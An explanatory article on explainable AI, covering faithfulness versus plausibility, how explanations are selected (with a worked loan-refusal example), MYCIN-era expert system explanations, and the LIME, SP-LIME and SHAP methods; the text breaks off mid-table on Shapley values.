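# Faithfulness and selection of explanations in explainable AI

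## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it well chosen

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. These people may be the engineers who built the system, a doctor deciding whether to trust its advice, or someone whose loan it helped to refuse. The research dates back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s and now covers the language models behind chatbots, which can write out reasons for their own answers.

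An explanation of a system's decision can be untrue of the system, or true but poorly chosen. Suppose a bank's software rejects a customer's application mainly because of her debts. The bank's explanation would be untrue if it said her income was too low, when the software had counted her income in her favour. It would be true but poorly chosen if it mentioned her short time in her job, which hardly affected the decision, and left out her debts. Researchers discuss the first problem under the heading of *faithfulness* and the second under *selection*.

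### A loan refusal with nothing hidden

In machine learning, a *model* is a calculation that takes in facts about a case, called *features*, and returns an answer, called a *prediction* even when it isn't a forecast. In most modern systems, a computer works out the calculation from past examples. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the result can have millions of interdependent values, too many for anyone to follow. But both problems also arise in a model small enough to work through by hand.

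Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 0.60, the score of somebody average in all respects, and approves anyone who ends at 0.50 or more. Each feature pushes the score up or down. One applicant's figures look like this:

| Feature | Contribution | Her score if this feature alone were average |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Missed payment | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Postcode | −0.10 | 0.28 |
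| Short job tenure | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Income | +0.08 | 0.10 |

The sum is 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.18, well short of the line, and the lender refuses her. The contributions simply add up, without affecting one another, so resetting a feature to average removes its contribution and does nothing else. (Real models are rarely this well behaved.)

An explanation of the result can take several forms. A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, as in the middle column above. A *rationale* is a subset of the input offered as the basis of the prediction, usually highlighted words in a text. Here it might be the debt and missed-payment boxes on her application form. A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, for example, "If your debt and payment record had been average, we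 would have approved you."

Free-text explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that free text can include information from outside the input, and that its loose form makes it harder to test than highlighted words, which a researcher can delete to see whether the prediction changes. Sun also counts *chains of thought*, the reasoning text that language models write before a final answer, as explanations.

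### True of the model, or just convincing

Telling this applicant "Your income was too low" would misreport the decision, because her income added 0.08 and she would have done worse with an average income. Most refused borrowers would still accept that reason, and it resembles the official wording. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" from the sample form in the US credit rules.

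Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and much of the field now uses this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Either can occur without the other. Their example is a text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that adds a paragraph of reasons to another model's predictions. It learns what good reasons sound like, but nothing ties its paragraphs to what the other model computed. Such a paragraph is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the prediction. They worry most about the courtroom, where a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the convincing reasons attached to it for the model's actual reasoning.

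Researchers therefore cannot measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In the loan example, we can check the explanation against the table. An opaque model has no such table, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on three assumptions discussed in a later section.

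Even with the table, it can be unclear whether "your income was too low" is true. If the income contribution is proportional to how far an applicant earns above the average, an otherwise identical applicant five times as far above it would get +0.40 instead of +0.08, finish on exactly 0.50 and pass. So "with a far higher income you would have been approved" is true, but "your income counted against you" is false. "Your income was too low" could mean either. Most readers would surely take it in the false sense, so it should be judged by that sense.

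Misreporting of this kind also happens in real credit checks. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of that February, describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the full judgment on BAILII, an online archive of court decisions, the information the firm gave her showed very good credit standing, but the profile actually used had marked her as not creditworthy. The Viennese court handling the dispute saw clear signs that the firm's account was false. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is close to a legal demand for faithfulness.

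Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, not judged yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough will find those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Measures of degree could show that a method is reliable enough for one task, or for one kind of input, even if it fails elsewhere. In the loan case, a lender who names only the debt and the missed payment has accounted for most of what the applicant lost, 0.37 out of 0.50.

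*Utility*, how far an explanation helps a person reach a goal, is another separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words as important whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true from the highlights about how the model worked.

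An explanation of the loan decision can also be well chosen but false. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We automatically refuse anyone who has a missed payment and above-average debt." No such rule exists, since a high enough income could outweigh both. But the explanation is short and clear, and if she acts on it and brings both features back to average, she reaches 0.55 and gets her loan. "Your short job tenure lowered your score" is faithful but poorly chosen, because it names the factor with the smallest effect.

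### Which truths, and for whom

Suppose a lender has the whole table and will state nothing false, and the applicant asks what would have changed the outcome. Resetting her debt alone is not enough, since it takes her only to 0.43. Resetting the missed payment, the postcode and the job tenure together, without the debt, also gives 0.43. Resetting debt and job tenure gives 0.46, debt and postcode 0.53, and debt and the missed payment 0.55. Either of the last two pairs would reverse the refusal, both changes in each pair are needed, and nothing in the model favours one pair over the other. This is the selection problem, and it remains even when the lender knows the model perfectly.

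What decides the choice is who is asking. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast the questions of the people who build such systems, who want to know whether the thing works as intended, with those of the people it judges, who ask whether the treatment was fair and what they could do differently next time. For this refusal, the useful facts divide roughly as follows:

- The applicant, if she means to apply again, wants the debt and the missed payment. She can pay down the debt and wait for the missed payment to age.
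- An auditor checking for discrimination wants the postcode, because where people live can stand in for a characteristic, such as race, that the law protects. The telling fact is that with her debt at average, the postcode alone would decide between refusal at 0.43 and approval at 0.53.
- A developer wants all five contributions and the starting value, including the income figure that helped her, plus the raw data behind them. Perhaps somebody recorded the missed payment against the wrong person.

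Even the applicant may have more than one question. Barocas and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals, which serve as advice for next time, from the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give, which work more like a justification. An applicant who wants to know what the lender held against her should be told about her postcode whether or not she can move house, though one who wants the loan may not care. The lender also cannot easily tell which change would be easiest for her. A renter, for example, might find it easier to move than to clear a debt. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because to tailor its advice to her life the lender would have to collect much more information about it, and so intrude on the autonomy that the explanation is meant to serve.

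Contributions also depend on a choice of comparison, because each one measures a difference from something. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask which other salary a person's salary should be compared with in a loan decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rules on credit refusals, accepts at least two answers. A lender may compare an applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose that the people who just pass tend to live in postcodes like hers and lose 0.08 for it on average. Compared with them, her postcode lowers her score by 0.02 instead of 0.10. Both figures are correct, but with the smaller one her postcode may well drop off the list of reasons.

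A complete explanation can be too long or complex to be useful. The CFPB considers that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Court of Justice, in the judgment on BAILII, ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

An experiment published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority partly supports them. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) gave 8,860 adults one of four explanations and had them judge the same five decisions by a simple credit algorithm, three of which were wrong. People who saw the data available to the algorithm, but not how it weighed them, judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Those who learned which features it used and how much each mattered did 3 to 4 percentage points worse, and those who also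 saw the exact decision rule did 7 points worse. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant and ignored their income of £280,000. Only 51% of the first group challenged that refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the decision rule. People given more detail nonetheless felt more confident that they could challenge a bad decision.

When the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, however, two of the more detailed explanations helped slightly. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was sensible. The study used invented applicants and a simplified algorithm, so the exact figures may not apply to real borrowers. Still, the groups saw the same decisions, and what people noticed about them depended on which facts they were shown.

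### When leaving something out misleads

Anyone who explains a decision has to omit things, and some omissions deceive. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example. Bob's loan model uses income, gender and years worked. When it rejects Alice and she asks why, Bob truthfully tells her that she would have succeeded with up to 10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years, applies again and gets the loan. But Bob never told her that she would also have succeeded the first time if she had identified as male.

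The same can be done to the refused applicant in the worked example. A lender who tells her about the debt and the missed payment but leaves out the postcode has told her nothing false. The omission misleads her only because she will naturally infer that her postcode played no part. Telling her "Your income was too low" would be a misreport, because it contradicts the table, and anyone who has the table could catch the error.

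The wording of an explanation also matters. "With average debt and no missed payment you would have been approved" is exactly right, but "We refused you because of your debt and your missed payment" wrongly suggests that these were the only reasons. The second sentence could be called unfaithful or badly chosen, depending on how complete a reader would take it to be, so the two problems are hard to separate here.

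An explanation can cause harm even when the lender acts in good faith. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may change a feature they were never told about. If this applicant pays off her debt and the missed payment drops off her record, but she takes a new job in the meantime, her job-tenure contribution might fall from −0.03 to −0.09. She would then score 0.49, and the lender would refuse her again.

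Lenders could be required to state in advance how they choose explanations. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first under the provider's own criteria. Bob broke his own rule in this way, because he had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest features, and changing gender alone was enough. But the two pairs in the worked example have two features each, so they tie under that rule. A lender that prefers the pair that clears the line by more will report the missed payment (0.55 against 0.53), while one that prefers the smallest total shift in score will report the postcode (0.35 against 0.37). Both rules sound reasonable, and a lender can look at the results before announcing which one it follows. Hinns and colleagues find that outside auditors have great difficulty detecting this kind of selection, sometimes even with the provider's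 full code.

The law supports selective explanations in some respects and limits them in others. Under the CFPB's reading, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, though Barocas and colleagues observe that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines "principal". The Court of Justice said it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the form Bob's answer took. But the same judgment (available on BAILII) also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the process used, and Bob's answer does not meet that requirement.

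This gives whoever writes the explanation a good deal of power. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer could use it to steer people away from contesting a decision. Giving the applicant several counterfactuals at once, or a tool for trying out changes herself, would reduce that power. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, because enough such answers would reveal the model.

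## Expert systems that reported the rules they used (1975 to 1993)

Anyone who had the table of contributions for the loan decision could check an explanation against it. The medical expert systems of the 1970s offered something close to that table. An *expert system* is a program that reasons with rules collected from human specialists, and since people had written the rules, the program could print the ones it had used. Faithful explanations were therefore fairly easy to produce, but making them useful to a doctor turned out to be much harder.

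### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, advised physicians on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then made each fact those rules needed a new goal. If no rule could supply a fact, it asked the physician.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the system's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then realised that an English version would also help physicians. Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

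*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a sample consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies with Rule 037 in English. It says it has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and is "gram-negative" (a reaction to a laboratory stain). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moves up one goal, and MYCIN replies that it needs the family to identify the organism using Rule 003. HOW goes in the other direction, showing how MYCIN established a finding. When the physician asks about the oxygen finding, MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

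MYCIN logged every goal and every rule it tried in a "history tree". It moved up the tree to answer a user's WHY question and down to answer a HOW question. Its rules used a library of only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, even a new one.

These traces were faithful by construction, because the program produced the English from the same rule it had run, and editing the rule also changed the explanation. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this method with "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance. People can change the code without changing canned text, so the two may disagree.

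But the guarantee covered only the rules. MYCIN could not read the code that decided when to try each rule, so its programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the explanation routines. The trace also lacked some of the reasons for MYCIN's behavior. Clancey (1983) points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. MYCIN therefore often raised one question before another only because the first question's rule had a lower number.

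### Why the traces disappointed doctors

MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a program. There is less evidence that traces fell short, and most of it comes from the people who built the systems. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug, and to say their questions aloud. One wanted to know why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyse the results.

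One problem was the amount of detail. Swartout shows how the advisor explained its handling of myxedema, a thyroid condition. Three of the four main steps move the condition between internal lists, and the other sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The reader has to infer that the program is about to lower the dose. Every line is true, so the fault lies in which details were selected. MYCIN's answers were shorter because each usually covered a single rule, but a physician had to call up all the rules to follow the whole argument.

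The traces also left out the reasons for the rules. Clancey's example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not record this because it could apply the rule without that information. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, such as when the child might otherwise die of the infection.

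Even a condition that belonged in the trace could mislead readers. One MYCIN rule about meningitis, an infection around the brain, applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age condition so that the program would not ask about their drinking. Someone reading the rule could mistake that condition for medical evidence.

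### Putting the reasons back

Clancey concluded that MYCIN's developers had left out their strategy for ordering hypotheses, the way they grouped diseases and findings, and the medical support for each rule. NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN, made the first two explicit. It had general "meta-rules", such as one to pursue unusual causes of the suspected disease after the common ones. Because NEOMYCIN ran these meta-rules, it could report its strategy as faithfully as MYCIN had reported its rules. The reworking took many hours of consultation with the original developers to recover the purpose of each condition in the rules.

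Clancey had a small program that explained 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules in terms of how an infection develops. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weakened. These facts are a good reason to believe the rule, but MYCIN never used them. An explanation that includes them is faithful only if readers can distinguish MYCIN's reasoning from the medical justification for it.

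Someone also has to decide how deep such an explanation should go. Clancey notes that the tetracycline explanation soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding, and that the right depth depends on the purpose and on what the listener already knows. A false reason can also be useful. Medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, although research has discredited that account.

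Swartout responded by building XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program and recorded why it wrote each part. He supplied causal facts about the heart drug digitalis and general principles of treatment. One principle was that if a finding can cause the same dangerous effect as too much of a drug, the program should check for it and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched the causal facts for matches and found low potassium and high calcium, both of which, like excess digitalis, can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. It then wrote a check for each. If a physician later asked why the program asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle behind that step and printed the causal chain. If the physician then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. Labels marked which steps were only record-keeping, so that explanations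 for medical staff could omit them.

The finished advisor did not use these causes while it ran. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. XPLAIN's explanations were therefore faithful to how the program came to be written. They were more closely tied to the program than Clancey's infection stories were, because the causes XPLAIN cited had produced the code.

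### Choosing steps by complexity and importance

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, directly addressed how to select explanations. Their prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of concepts linked by rules. Whoever built the network scored each concept for complexity and importance, and each rule for complexity. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

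To explain a chain of causes, the program worked as follows:

1. It set a detail level two points above the user's expertise. Each request for more detail added another two.
2. It kept the concepts at both ends of the chain.
3. Between them, it kept every concept whose complexity lay between the expertise level and the detail level, inclusive. Simpler concepts would be obvious to this user and harder ones too technical.
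4. It also kept any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, whatever its complexity.
5. It bridged the gaps with broader statements. If A leads to B and B to C, and B has dropped out, the program stated that A leads to C.
6. If a rule linking two of the remaining concepts was itself too complex for the user, it added a short stored text explaining the link.

Their example is how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. These are the steps that different users would see:

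| Step in the chain | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | yes | yes | yes |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | – | – | – |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | – | – | yes |
| Bone breakdown | – | yes | yes |
| High blood calcium | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | – | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based stones | – | – | – |
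| Kidney stones | yes | yes | yes |

High blood calcium is too simple for the user at level 6, whose complexity range is 6 to 8, but it stays in because its importance score is 8, exactly two points above the user's level.

All three explanations come from the same network that the program reasons with, and none contains a false step. Only the choice of steps changes with the reader. Each rule has a number for how certain its conclusion is, but the sample answers to this question leave those numbers out, so a series of likely links reads as if it were certain.

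The scoring also has odd effects. Because the importance threshold rises with expertise, a concept of importance 4 always reaches a user at level 2 but may not reach one at level 3, however difficult it is. A single importance score per concept is also crude because, as Wallis and Shortliffe observe, the same biochemical detail can be unimportant for hormone disorders and essential for another group of diseases. They wanted later systems to work out the scores from context. They reported no test with users, so it remained unknown whether physicians would have preferred these explanations.

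### A second program to do the explaining

All these systems kept some link between the explanation and the program's own knowledge. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued for loosening that link. They said that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users, and that a good explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and include knowledge the system never used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a separate program.

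Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe how a prototype called REX worked. The expert system passed on clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which ones reached the explainer. The explainer then used its own knowledge of the subject to build an argument that accounted for those clues, and another module put the argument into English. The resulting "line of explanation" could differ from the expert system's line of reasoning.

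In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) defends this by comparing it with how people explain. Human experts remember only part of how they solved a problem. When asked, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material, and Wick suggests that this freedom may be partly why human explanations are so good. He adds that the second program might find exceptions that a rule learned from experience did not cover, and that the explainer could substitute an easier method if the system's own was too complicated for a user.

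That last proposal gives up a great deal. In Wick's own words, the explainer reconstructs "plausible connections" between parts of the reasoning it has observed. The clues are real, but the path between them may be one the expert system never took. Suppose a system reaches the right diagnosis through a bad rule. A trace would expose the rule, whereas a reconstruction might offer a sound textbook argument in its place, and the physician would trust the system more than it deserved. How serious this is depends on how many clues get through the filter. The comparison with human experts doesn't help much, since it supports the claim that people find such accounts natural and says little about whether the accounts are true. (Free-text explanations by language models raise the same question again.)

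Others thought that builders could meet users' needs without this sacrifice. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, drew up a list from their work on the Explainable Expert System, a framework that continued Swartout's approach. Their first requirement was "fidelity", by which they meant what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. To ensure it, a system had to generate its explanations directly from the knowledge it used to solve problems, which rules out canned text and, by the same logic, a separate explainer with knowledge of its own. The other requirements were:

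- knowledge from several sources, including definitions and a record of the run;
- natural, coherent language;
- answers to follow-up questions;
- more than one way of explaining the same thing;
- sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals, and to the conversation so far;
- room to add new types of question;
- portability to other subjects;
- the ability to learn better strategies from experience.

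A program built with the framework shows how an explanation could be selective and still meet the first requirement. The program advised programmers on improving their LISP code and recommended, for example, replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Its knowledge base contained many differences between the two commands, but it mentioned only the one relevant to the user's goal of making code easier to maintain. It also defined a technical term that this user did not know.

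Neither approach was widely adopted. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues wrote in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that developers had been slow to adopt the Explainable Expert System, probably because the extra knowledge it required seemed to have little to do with getting the right answer. REX left the expert system unchanged but had to repeat much of that system's reasoning. Lacave and Diez found in a 2004 survey that most expert systems in use gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

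## Approximating an opaque model with a simple one (2016 to 2018)

MYCIN could print its reasons because people had written its rules, but a model learned from examples has no such rules to print. A *random forest*, for instance, combines the answers of many decision trees, sometimes a thousand. A programmer could print the path a case took through every tree, and the printout would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it. The inputs may be unreadable too, since many text models replace each word with a *word embedding*, a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

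A researcher can explain an opaque model by studying its behaviour instead of its internal calculation. The researcher fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and uses it as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which does this for one prediction at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any kind of model, because it only has to run the model.

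### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose a model labels a product review negative. LIME makes thousands of variants of the review by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word present, to match the original model's outputs as closely as possible. Variants that resemble the original review count for more in the fit. These weights are a feature attribution. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

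As a formula, the explanation of a case x is:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- f is the opaque model, and G is the family of simple models that the explainer may choose from. Here G contains linear models.
- πₓ(z) is the closeness of a variant z to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
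- L is the loss of fidelity, the sum over all variants of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))². The z′ is the same variant written as a list of words present or absent. If a variant has closeness 0.9, and the model gives it 0.8 where the surrogate gives 0.6, it adds 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 to the loss.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more.

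The last term already makes a selection. With K set to 2, LIME would explain the refused loan from the first section by the debt and the missed payment, which lowered the score most, and would leave out the postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues note that K could depend on how much a user can handle, but they kept it constant. However, the formula keeps whichever K features best reproduce the model's outputs near this case, regardless of what the reader wants to know, so an auditor and an applicant would get the same two reasons.

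The choice of building blocks also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of image patches can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME's explanations faithful, but the loss L measures only fidelity, the match between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. A surrogate could match the model on every variant yet reach its answers in a different way. The match may also be poor, since a complicated model need not be roughly linear even close to one case. LIME can measure the remaining error and show it to the user.

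Several settings were matters of judgement, including σ, the distance measure and the way of making variants. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey, catalogues the many replacements researchers have tried. Some versions draw more realistic variants, some estimate how many variants a stable explanation needs, and others fit a decision tree instead of the linear model.

### Choosing which cases to show

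A user learns little from one explanation about whether to trust the model in general, and won't read thousands. The less well-known second half of Ribeiro and colleagues' paper assumes that a user will look at B explained cases, and introduces a method, *submodular pick*, for choosing them.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case and records Wᵢⱼ, the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of case i. For text, a feature's overall importance is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so features that help explain many cases score highly. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME aims to find the set of B cases with the greatest coverage.

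Take four loan applicants, with two features in each explanation and every weight equal to 1:

| Applicant | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, missed payment |
| 2 | Debt, missed payment |
| 3 | Debt, postcode |
| 4 | Income, job tenure |

Debt appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. The missed payment gets √2, or 1.41, and the other three features get 1 each. The method greedily adds the case that raises coverage most. Applicants 1 and 2 tie at 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.14, and the method picks applicant 1. After that, applicant 2 would add nothing, applicant 3 would add 1 for the postcode, and applicant 4 would add 2. With a budget of two, the user sees applicants 1 and 4.

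Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The greedy method is fast and always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee holds because coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a case never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to the best coverage, and after B steps less than 1/e of the original gap is left.

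In the example, though, the user never learns that the model uses postcodes. The method measures a feature's importance by how often it appears in the explanations and how much weight it has there, but a rare feature can be the one an auditor is looking for. Because the method ignores the signs of the weights, it also counts a feature as covered once it has appeared anywhere, even if it helps some applicants and hurts others.

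*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a LIME explanation for every case before it can choose any. Users may therefore run it on only part of their data. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020) reports running it on 20% of the training and validation data.

### The first experiments

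Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for a person to see which words they used. They trained these models on reviews of books and DVDs, and each model used at most ten words for any review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used. This is decent evidence of faithfulness for small models, but it only concerns which words mattered, and the same check can't be done on opaque models because the words they use aren't known.

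They then simulated users who had to choose between two random forests. On the validation data available for comparing them, the forests' accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, but on the test data it differed by at least 5. The gap came from ten planted features that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. Each simulated user distrusted any planted feature that appeared in an explanation, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, users chose best when they saw LIME explanations of cases selected by submodular pick. The advantage over LIME with randomly selected cases was greatest when users saw only a few cases.

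The human experiments used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0% on the standard test, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored 88.6% on the same test. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the second version did better, scoring 69.0% to the original's 57.3%.

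Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without technical training could pick the better of two classifiers when the worse one had the higher standard test score. They recruited 100 online workers for each condition and showed them six posts, with six words explaining each classification. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75% picked the better classifier when the posts were chosen at random and explained with LIME. Choosing the posts with submodular pick raised the share further.

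Other workers improved the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. In the first of three rounds, ten people marked words, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person. In each later round, five new people worked on each resulting classifier. The process took just under 11 minutes of human time per finished classifier and made the classifiers much more accurate on the web pages. Workers who saw cases chosen by submodular pick removed 200 words on average, while those who saw random cases removed 157.

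In the best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

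These human studies measured utility. In each, the model had a fault, such as relying on snow or a message header, that people could recognise on sight once the explanation showed it. A model that wrongly relies on a feature that looks sensible would be a harder test.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights depend on settings that its inventors chose by judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used game theory to make the choice in a principled way. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had proposed a method for dividing a payoff among the people who produced it. He imagined them joining one at a time, noted how much the payoff rose as each one joined, and averaged each person's increases over every possible order of arrival.

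Here the features are the people and the model's output is the payoff. For a model with M features, the *Shapley value* of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features added before feature i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in v when i is added to S.

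Others had already explained models with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a number for each feature present. They then named three properties that such an explanation should have:

- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
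- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

They proved that only Shapley values have all three. Their version is called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out the more traditional list of axioms, which also includes *symmetry*, which requires that two features that always contribute the same amount get the same score.

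The contributions in the loan table are Shapley values, because each feature shifts the score by the same amount whatever order the features are added in.

The proof assumes that v is already fixed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v matters because it determines what a feature's absence means. The two figures for the applicant's postcode, 0.10 and 0.02, came from different comparison groups, and each is the unique Shapley value for its own v. Lundberg and Lee define v as the model's average output given the known features. In practice, they often fill in the unknown features as if all features were independent, which can produce combinations that never occur in real life. Later attacks on LIME and SHAP exploited this weakness.

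They also found a direct link to LIME. Its formula yields Shapley values if Ω is zero and a variant that keeps s of the M features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s from M) × s × (M − s) ]

With five features, a variant that keeps one or four of them gets a weight of 0.20, and one that keeps two or three gets 0.07. LIME's weights, by contrast, shrink as more of the input is removed. Lundberg and Lee called the new method Kernel SHAP, and it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. But setting Ω to zero also removes the limit of K features. SHAP gives every feature a score, so whoever decides how many scores to display makes the selection.

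### Two models with the same scores

Two models each take inputs A and B. The first outputs 1 only if both inputs are present, the second outputs 1 if either is, and each outputs 0 otherwise. In this example, both inputs are present.

| | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
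| What A adds if it comes first | 0 | 1 |
| What A adds if it comes second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Output after removing A | 0 | 1 |

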